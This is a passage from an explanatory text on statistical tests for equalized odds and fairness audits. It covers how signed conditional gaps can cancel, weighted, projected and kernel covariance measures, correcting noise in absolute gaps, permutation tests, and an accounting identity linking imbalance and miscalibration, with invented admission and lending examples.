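A tester doesn't know those signs in advance and can't learn them from the data used for the test, because anyone who could choose a sign for each person could make every product positive and reject any model. Scheidegger and colleagues therefore split the sample. In their simulations, they used 30 per cent of it to run both regressions, multiply the residuals and fit a third regression that predicts the product from the conditioning variable. They then used the sign of the predicted product as the weight in the remaining 70 per cent.

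Their other version uses the whole sample with several fixed weights. One weight is 1 for everyone. The others, seven by default for a single conditioning variable, are −1 below some cut-off and +1 above it. The test takes the largest T in absolute value and compares it with a stricter threshold, because trying eight weights makes a large T more likely to occur by chance. In the example, a cut-off at 50 gives an average of −5, which is as informative as +5. But if the conditional covariances alternated between +5 and −5, no single cut-off could give an average above 2.5 in absolute value, while learned weights could still reach 5.

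For yes/no decisions and two groups, the version with learned weights has a much stronger guarantee. Two yes/no variables with zero conditional covariance are conditionally independent, so any dependence shows up in the covariance. Scheidegger and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, the test's power approaches 100 per cent against every violation of conditional independence, provided the regressions are accurate enough and the learned signs become correct. They extend this to variables with more than two categories. A hospital could use the test to check whether its decisions to offer extra help depend on group among patients with the same need, even though need is continuous.

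### What the weights cost

Weighting lowers power when there is no cancellation. Testing on 70 per cent of the data makes T about 16 per cent smaller, and a test with eight fixed weights may need a T of up to about 2.7, instead of 1.96, to reject.

Scheidegger and colleagues showed this trade-off in a simulation with 200 observations. They let one variable affect another through a function that they varied gradually from a straight line to a parabola. With the straight line, the conditional covariance was always positive, and the unweighted test had the most power. With the parabola, the conditional covariance was negative for low values of the conditioning variable, positive for high ones, and zero on average. The unweighted test rejected conditional independence no more often than it would by chance, but both weighted versions kept considerable power.

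They then tried 81 versions of each of three set-ups. The weighted tests sometimes had high power where the unweighted test had little. The unweighted test never had as large an advantage, but it was somewhat better in many versions, including most versions of the set-up with the most complicated relationships.

On real data, they tested which variables help predict an outcome once all the others are known. These were the numbers of significant variables after correction for multiple testing:

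| Data | Variables tested | Unweighted | Learned weights | Fixed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House prices in Boston | 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares of 39,644 news articles | 58 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Power output of wave farms | 32 | 0 | 11 | 32 |

The clearest case is the wave data, where the 32 variables are the coordinates of 16 energy converters. By symmetry, either all of them should affect output or none should. Moving a converter in one direction presumably raises output in some layouts and lowers it in others, which would explain why the unweighted test found no dependence.

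### Differences in spread

With numerical predictions, the weighted test can still miss unfairness. In the earlier example of people with a true outcome of 50, the model predicts 50 for everyone in group A but 30 or 70 for members of group B. Both groups' predictions average 50, so the conditional covariance is zero under any weighting.

Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, give a similar example in which one variable is the square of another plus noise. The covariance between them is zero because the parabola falls on one side as much as it rises on the other. Their solution is to learn a transformation of the variable as well as a weight. Applied to fairness, the test would work as follows:

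1. On half of the data, predict people's group from the model's score and the true outcome together, and subtract what the outcome alone predicts.
2. On the other half, calculate the result of step 1 for each person and use it in place of the score in the generalised covariance measure.

In the example with predictions of 30, 50 and 70, everyone with a true outcome of 50 and a prediction of 50 is in group A, and everyone with a prediction of 30 or 70 is in group B. If the groups are equally large, step 1 gives +0.5 for everyone in group A and −0.5 for everyone in group B. Those values match the group residuals, so every product is +0.25 and nothing cancels.

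Lundborg and colleagues test whether one variable helps predict the average value of another, which they call conditional mean dependence. To catch the difference in spread, the tester has to use the score to predict group. Membership of one of two groups is a yes/no variable, and for such a variable conditional mean dependence is the same as full conditional dependence. If the tester instead uses group to predict the model's score, the test detects only differences in average score and again misses the difference in spread.

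If equalized odds holds, the result of step 1 should be close to zero for everyone, so the top and bottom of the formula for T are both close to zero. Much of the paper is a proof that T still behaves like a standard normal variable. T also depends on how the data are split, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging it over many random splits, although this averaging makes the test somewhat too cautious.

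They compared the test with others on simulated samples of 10,000 to 40,000, using random forests for the regressions. In one set-up the conditional covariances averaged zero, in another they were zero everywhere, and in the third the effect of one variable reversed with the sign of another. Only the projected measure had good power in all three. The weighted measure with learned weights had reasonable power when the covariances only averaged zero, but none when they were zero everywhere. With the averaged T, the projected measure also kept its false positive rate below 5 per cent, while most of the other tests rejected too often.

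### Zero on average or zero everywhere

A test can also avoid choosing a transformation by using very many at once. A kernel is a formula for how similar two values are, such as the one in the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. It lets a test cover a whole family of functions by comparing people in pairs. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (Fernández and Rivera, 2022) uses a kernel for the weights. Its test takes the largest result that any weight function in the family can produce, instead of learning one weight function.

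In April 2026, Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, used kernels for the two variables themselves. For equalized odds, their measure is zero only if

average over outcomes of [conditional covariance of f(score) and group] = 0

for every function f in the family. With a suitable kernel, the family is rich enough to detect differences in spread and shape as well as in averages.

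But the covariances are still averaged over outcomes. Bergen and colleagues distinguish "mean-zero" tests, which check whether conditional covariances average to zero, from "a.s.-zero" tests, which check whether they are zero almost surely, meaning at every outcome except perhaps a set with probability zero. The unweighted measure and Bergen and colleagues' own measure are mean-zero tests, while the weighted and projected measures are a.s.-zero tests.

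This difference matters for three examples used so far. With equally large groups, the same mix of true outcomes in both, plenty of data and accurate regressions, the definitions imply these results:

| Example | Unweighted | Weighted | Projected | Kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional gaps of +20, +20, −20 and −20 | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Correct predictions for group A, reverse order for group B | Misses | Catches | Catches | Misses |
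| Equal averages at every outcome, wider spread in group B | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |

The kernel measure catches the gaps of +20 and −20 because group B's predictions are more spread out overall. It misses the reversed predictions because both groups receive the same predictions overall (20, 40, 60 and 80). When the groups have the same mix of outcomes, averaging over outcomes makes the measure compare only their overall distributions of predictions, so it tests demographic parity, not equalized odds.

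The projected measure catches the reversed predictions only if its regressions can represent interactions between the prediction and the true outcome. A prediction of 20 suggests group A if the true outcome is 20 and group B if it is 80. A regression that only adds separate effects for the prediction and the outcome would not detect this pattern.

Bergen and colleagues could have made their measure an a.s.-zero test by combining the score with the outcome in one kernel, as an older kernel test does. They chose not to because this can magnify the effects of regression errors and make the test reject too often in small and moderate samples.

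Their simulations, which used seven conditioning variables and samples of 500 to 2,000, support that caution. Conditional independence held in four set-ups. With random forests, the kernel measure's false positive rate was close to 5 per cent in three of them and approached it in the fourth as the samples grew. Every other test rejected too often in several cases. In two of the three set-ups where conditional independence failed, the ordinary conditional covariance averaged zero, and the kernel measure had at least as much power as any other test. But neither of these two resembled the reversed predictions, because in both some other function of the variables had a non-zero average covariance.

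The ranking also depended on tuning. In the main simulations, the projected measure wrongly rejected conditional independence more than half the time in three of the four set-ups where it held. Bergen and colleagues then repeated the simulations, giving the measure's random forests the same settings as their own. In the hardest of the four set-ups, its false positive rate fell to about 5 per cent, better than any other test's. With the new settings, the unweighted measure had the most power of any test when one variable had a small linear effect on the other. A test of equalized odds conditions on one outcome instead of seven variables, which makes the regressions easier, but a badly tuned regression can still make a fair model fail.

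## How to check a fairness result for cancellation

An auditor can find most cancellation without a specialized test by comparing the groups within narrow ranges of the outcome before averaging. In an invented example, a college uses a model to predict exam marks and admits anyone with a predicted mark of at least 50 to an advanced course. The audit covers 800 students, 400 from each of two groups. The model makes only four different predictions, and each group has exactly 100 students in each range of actual marks, which keeps the arithmetic short.

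| Actual mark | Group | Predicted 35 | Predicted 45 | Predicted 55 | Predicted 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | A | 30 | 34 | 24 | 12 |
| | B | 52 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| 40–49 | A | 24 | 30 | 28 | 18 |
| | B | 30 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| 50–59 | A | 20 | 28 | 30 | 22 |
| | B | 12 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| 60 or more | A | 12 | 24 | 34 | 30 |
| | B | 4 | 12 | 32 | 52 |

The college admits 49.5 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, so the model looks fair.

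### Step 1: tabulate and plot the gap by outcome

Equalized odds is a condition at every outcome, so the auditor starts with the admission rates in each range of actual marks. A 95 per cent interval for each gap is

gap ± 1.96 × √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ],

where p is a group's admission rate in that range and n its number of students.

| Actual mark | Admitted, A | Admitted, B | Gap in points (A minus B) | 95% interval |
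| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 36% | 16% | +20 | +8 to +32 |
| 40–49 | 46% | 34% | +12 | −1 to +25 |
| 50–59 | 52% | 66% | −14 | −27 to −1 |
| 60 or more | 64% | 84% | −20 | −32 to −8 |
| **Average, signs kept** | 49.5% | 50% | −0.5 | −7 to +6 |
| **Average, signs dropped** | | | 16.5 | |

Weak students do better if they belong to group A, and strong students do better if they belong to group B.

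Grouping people by prediction instead of outcome checks calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome in every group. Among students with a predicted mark of 65, 63 per cent of group A and 84 per cent of group B got 50 or more. Among those with a predicted mark of 35, the figures are 37 and 16 per cent, so these gaps also have opposite signs.

Fairlearn can produce the table in Step 1. *Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial for the toolkit, explains that users can name "control features" within which to compare the groups. The auditor can use the range of actual marks as one of these features. The toolkit's built-in summary of differences drops the signs, so the auditor should subtract the groups' rates directly.

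*A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (Tygert, 2021) avoids choosing between wide and narrow ranges by plotting a running total. To apply the method here, an auditor sorts everyone by actual mark, compares members of each group with their nearest neighbours from the other, and adds up the signed differences in that order. The slope of the line over any stretch is the average gap there. In one of Tygert's synthetic examples, splitting the data into 10 ranges smoothed away sudden jumps in the gap and splitting it into 50 was too noisy in places, but the running total showed the jumps clearly.

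Dividing the students' running total by four makes its final value equal the signed average. The result is 5 points after the lowest range, then 8, 4.5 and −0.5 after the next three. When plotted, a line that climbs and comes back down indicates cancellation. Tygert summarizes the plot with Kuiper's statistic, the distance from the line's lowest point to its highest, which is 8.5 points here.

### Step 2: report the signed and absolute averages together

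The signed average shows whether one group has an overall advantage, and the absolute average shows how large the gaps typically are. Their ratio is

ratio = |signed average| / absolute average,

with the same weights in both averages. It is 1 if every gap has the same sign and 0 if the gaps cancel completely. For the students it is 0.5 / 16.5 = 0.03.

A low ratio is evidence of cancellation only if the absolute average is larger than chance would produce, because random gaps also have mixed signs. With K equally large ranges and a perfectly fair model, the expected size of the signed average is about 1/√K times the expected absolute average. The ratio is therefore roughly 0.5 with four ranges and 0.2 with 25, so an auditor who uses many ranges will get a low ratio even from a fair model.

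### Step 3: vary the cut-off

Since a gap can be small at one cut-off and large at another, the auditor repeats the calculation at several. These are the results for three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Students admitted | Signed average | Absolute average | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 77% | +3.0 | 11.0 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 50% | −0.5 | 16.5 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 22.5% | −4.0 | 11.0 | 0.36 |

The signed average is smallest at the college's own cut-off, where the absolute average is largest. The auditor should also list the admission rate, because a cut-off that admits everyone or nobody makes every gap zero.

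Published audits sometimes use a much finer grid of cut-offs. *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust finished predictions, measures accuracy and the demographic parity gap at 25 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests a training method, and it retrains its model for each of nine cut-offs because its fairness penalty depends on the cut-off. An auditor testing a finished model should change only the cut-off, without retraining.

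### Step 4: check for shrinkage

Suppose the college adopted this model to replace one with larger gaps. The earlier model predicted 20, 40, 60 and 80 for the students who now get 35, 45, 55 and 65, so every prediction has moved halfway towards 50.

| | Earlier model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of predictions | 21.5 | 10.8 |
| Absolute average gap in predicted marks | 7.7 | 3.9 |
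| The same gap in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Absolute average gap in admissions, cut-off of 60 | 16.5 points | 11.0 points |
| The same gap when each model admits its top 398 students | 16.5 points | 16.5 points |

The gap in predicted marks has halved, but so has the spread of the predictions. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation removes the apparent improvement. The auditor should use one standard deviation for everyone, because standardizing each group separately would erase the differences between them.

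Admissions at a cut-off of 60 also look fairer under the new model, but only because it admits 180 students instead of 398. If both models admit the same number, they choose the same people. The earlier predictions may have been too extreme, so a narrower spread isn't necessarily a fault. The auditor should also compare the models' accuracy.

### Step 5: repeat within subgroups

Gaps can also cancel between subgroups with the same outcome. Suppose that half of the students in each group are women, and that the 40–49 range divides like this:

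| | Admitted, A | Admitted, B | Gap in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 30 of 50 | 12 of 50 | +36 | +18 to +54 |
| Women | 16 of 50 | 22 of 50 | −12 | −31 to +7 |
| Everyone | 46 of 100 | 34 of 100 | +12 | −1 to +25 |

The combined gap was too uncertain to count as a disparity, but the gap among men was three times as large. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) similarly found that overall comparisons between pairs of models for recidivism and lending hid large differences in fairness between subgroups.

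*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) automates the search for subgroups. The method sorts people by a characteristic such as age, subtracts the overall mean residual from each person's residual, and keeps a running sum of the results. If the sum moves further from zero than chance would explain, it splits the data at that age and searches each part again. A second test uses squared residuals to find subgroups whose predictions are less reliable.

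This search can miss cancellation because it splits on one characteristic at a time. It would not split the earlier table of two groups of four, because the errors there are all the same size and average zero within each group and at each outcome. The auditor has to look at group and outcome together, as in Step 1.

### Why absolute values are not enough

If signed averages hide unfairness, it might seem simplest to use absolute values everywhere. But chance differences then add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a fair model accepts half of the people in both groups, and a range contains 100 people from each. The measured gap has a standard deviation of

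√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.071,

and the average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The expected absolute gap is therefore about 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. Averaging over more ranges of the same size makes this figure more stable but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

The bias can also distort comparisons between models. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. The original model has a rate of 0.5 in both groups, and an update raises the smaller group's rate to 0.55, so the true gap grows by 5 points. But noise inflates the original model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the updated model's by only 0.04, so the expected measured increase is 3.05 points. Averaging ten independent audits cuts the standard deviation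 to about a third but leaves the expected increase at 3.05 points, so the wrong answer looks more precise.

Measures that cover every cut-off, such as ABCC and ABROCA, have the same problem. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) found in simulations that chance inflates ABROCA even when the groups' true curves are identical.

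### Subtracting the noise

Lum and colleagues correct the variance of a model's performance across groups by subtracting the part that sampling noise is expected to add:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance of the groups' figures.

For two groups, the observed variance is half the squared gap, so doubling both sides gives

corrected squared gap = (measured gap)² − [ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ].

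An auditor can subtract the sampling variance from the squared gap within each range and average the results. For the students, the squared gaps average 285 and the sampling variances average 42, both in squared percentage points. The difference is 243, and its square root is a typical gap of 15.6 points, compared with 16.9 before the correction. Noise therefore explains little of the disparity. For a fair model, the corrected squared gap would average about zero.

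Some corrected values will be negative. Lum and colleagues set a negative final estimate to zero, since a variance can't be negative. The auditor should do this only after averaging over the ranges, because setting negative values to zero before averaging would bring back much of the upward bias.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. They are often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. The observed data already contain sampling noise, and each new draw adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much from each bootstrap estimate as from the original estimate. In simulations with 5,000 people in 100 equally large groups and no true disparity, nominal 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value with no correction or a single one, but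 contained it 99.7 per cent of the time with the double correction. When both group sizes and true performance varied, the intervals contained the true value 10 per cent of the time with no correction, 60 per cent with a single correction and 93 per cent with the double correction.

### Permutation tests and split samples

A permutation test gives the absolute average a fair comparison, because every shuffled data set has the same upward bias. For the students, the auditor would

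1. shuffle the group labels among the students in each range of actual marks;
2. recalculate the absolute average gap;
3. repeat this thousands of times and count how often the result is at least 16.5 points.

Under a normal approximation, the shuffled averages would centre on about 5 points, one in twenty would exceed about 9, and fewer than one in 100,000 would reach 16.5.

Shuffling within each range matters because shuffling everyone together tests whether the groups have the same distribution of features and outcomes, which can be false even when the model is fair. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues explain this problem in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020). For classifiers, they instead shuffle people with positive outcomes separately from those with negative ones. With numerical outcomes, the ranges must be narrow enough that the groups have similar outcomes within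 each range.

Shuffling can also produce too many false positives when a test compares averages and the groups have different spreads. Suppose one group has 100 people and a standard deviation of 3, and the other has 900 people and a standard deviation of 1. If their true means are equal, a permutation test of the difference in means at the 5 per cent level rejects about 36 per cent of the time, because shuffling mixes the groups and so understates how much the small group's mean varies. DiCiccio and colleagues solve this by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, in the original data and after each shuffle.

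None of these tests is valid if the auditor first searches the same data for the ranges with the largest gaps. The auditor can avoid this by splitting the sample, choosing the ranges on one half and testing them on the other, as with the learned weights in the covariance tests. Debelak's method does much the same when it puts unordered categories such as occupations in order.

Suppose an auditor examines a random half of the students and finds that the gap appears to change sign at a mark of 50. The auditor then divides the other half at that mark. If the admission rates in this second half match those in the full data, the gaps are +16 percentage points below 50 (95 per cent interval +3 to +29) and −17 above (−30 to −4). Both remain significant, although halving the sample makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

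### What an audit can still miss

With 100 people per group in a range and acceptance rates near one half, an audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 percentage points. With 25 per group, the gap must be about 40 points for the same chance of detection. Measures that cover all cut-offs, such as ABROCA, need large samples too. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) tested ABROCA by shuffling group labels. With 500 people per group, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a disparity only if the areas under the groups' ROC curves differed by at least 0.1, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

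Subgroups quickly become too small to check reliably. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that combining six attributes can produce 2,592 subgroups. The COMPAS data in *Measuring Group Fairness* include 3,175 African-American defendants but only 31 Asian and 11 Native American ones. The model marks 73 per cent of the Native American defendants as high-risk, with a bootstrap interval from 49 to 100 per cent. Even that interval may be wrong, because *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples.

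When data are scarce, whether a model passes depends on where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who presumes that a model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Suppose the standard is 70 per cent accuracy and a model is right for 12 of the 20 people in a subgroup. Their formula gives a plausible range of about 42 to 78 per cent for the model's accuracy. Because that range includes 70 per cent, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. If an audit finds no significant cancellation in small samples, the model has passed only by the optimist's standard.

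Repeating the comparison in many subgroups also produces false alarms. Dividing the students by gender gives eight gaps. If the model were fair, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of eight independent 95 per cent intervals would exclude zero. The gap of 36 points among men remains statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, describe two stronger forms of protection. To certify that a model performs adequately, they calculate bounds that hold for all subgroups at once, using the bootstrap to estimate the likely size of the largest error across all of them. In one example, they bound performance on all 1,275 ranges that start and end on a grid of 51 points, so nobody has to choose ranges in advance. To flag problems, they limit the expected share of false flags. They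 used this method, with a limit of 10 per cent, to check 58 subgroups in the COMPAS data for false positive rates at least 5 points above average.

Errors in the recorded outcome are harder to handle, because they can hide cancellation or make it appear where there is none. Suppose that 20 per cent of the students recorded below 50 belong above it, and 20 per cent of those recorded above 50 belong below it, with the errors random in both groups. The recorded gaps of +16 and −17 points would then come from true gaps of about +27 and −28, but the signed average would be −0.5 in both cases.

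Suppose instead that a fair model admits 20 per cent of weak students and 80 per cent of strong ones in both groups, but 20 per cent of the outcomes in group A are recorded incorrectly. The recorded admission rates in group A become 32 and 68 per cent, so the audit finds gaps of +12 percentage points for weak students and −12 for strong ones. Neither more data nor a permutation test will fix this.

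An auditor can at least check the result under different assumptions about the errors. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, where the records may miss some re-offending. It tests whether the racial disparities would disappear if white defendants really re-offended as often as the records show black defendants did. Under most of the error patterns it considers, the disparities would be larger than measured.

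### An accounting identity with signed terms

In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that links two kinds of unfairness to accuracy. It applies to globally calibrated scores, which means that among all people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 per cent have a positive outcome. For yes/no outcomes, the identity is

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group A's share of actual positives − its share of actual negatives).

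Imbalance is a weighted sum of the conditional gaps in scores. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in average outcome between people from different groups with the same score. The weight at each outcome or score is

p(1 − p) × (share of all people with that outcome or score),

where p is group A's share of those people. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If the groups have different rates of positive outcomes and the model makes errors, the budget isn't zero, so the model can't be both balanced and calibrated for each group. A more accurate model has a smaller budget.

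But both sums keep their signs. Elzayn and Goldin call them "net" violations and state openly that unfairness in one direction can offset unfairness in the other. Their imbalance term is the average conditional covariance between score and group, the quantity that the unweighted covariance test estimates, and it has the same blind spot. An invented example of 200 borrowers shows how much the identity can conceal:

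| Score | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 |

The scores are globally calibrated, since 70 of the 100 people with a score of 0.7 repaid, as did 30 of the 100 with a score of 0.3. However, the scores do not predict who will repay in group A, while they predict it well in group B. Among borrowers who repaid, the average score is 0.50 in group A and 0.66 in group B, a gap of −0.16. Among those who defaulted, the gap is +0.16. The repayment rate in group A is 40 points lower than in group B at a score of 0.7 and 40 points higher at 0.3. All the weights are equal, so the gaps cancel, and imbalance and miscalibration are both zero. The budget is also zero, because each group contains half of the people who repaid and half of those who defaulted.

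Imbalance and miscalibration can also offset each other, and they always sum to zero when the groups have equal rates of positive outcomes. In that case, a model that gives group A higher scores than group B for both positive and negative outcomes has positive imbalance and an equally large negative miscalibration, but neither is visible in the total.

A total can also be zero because every gap is zero. Elzayn and Goldin give an example with a numerical outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half, and group A makes up 10 per cent of the lower half and 90 per cent of the upper. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome, so every gap in both sums is zero, even though the model makes errors and the groups have very different outcomes. The lender's model also has a total of zero, so the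 total alone can't be used to tell whether a model has no gaps or has gaps that cancel.

The claim that accuracy and fairness go together has the same limit. A perfect model has no gaps of either kind, but if the model is imperfect, a smaller budget guarantees only a smaller net total. Elzayn and Goldin note that a regulator who rejects offsets could instead target the largest imbalance at any outcome, or the sum of the absolute imbalances. An auditor who uses the identity should therefore publish the separate gaps alongside the total. For the lender, the gaps are 0.16 in scores and 40 points in repayment rates, and the total is zero.
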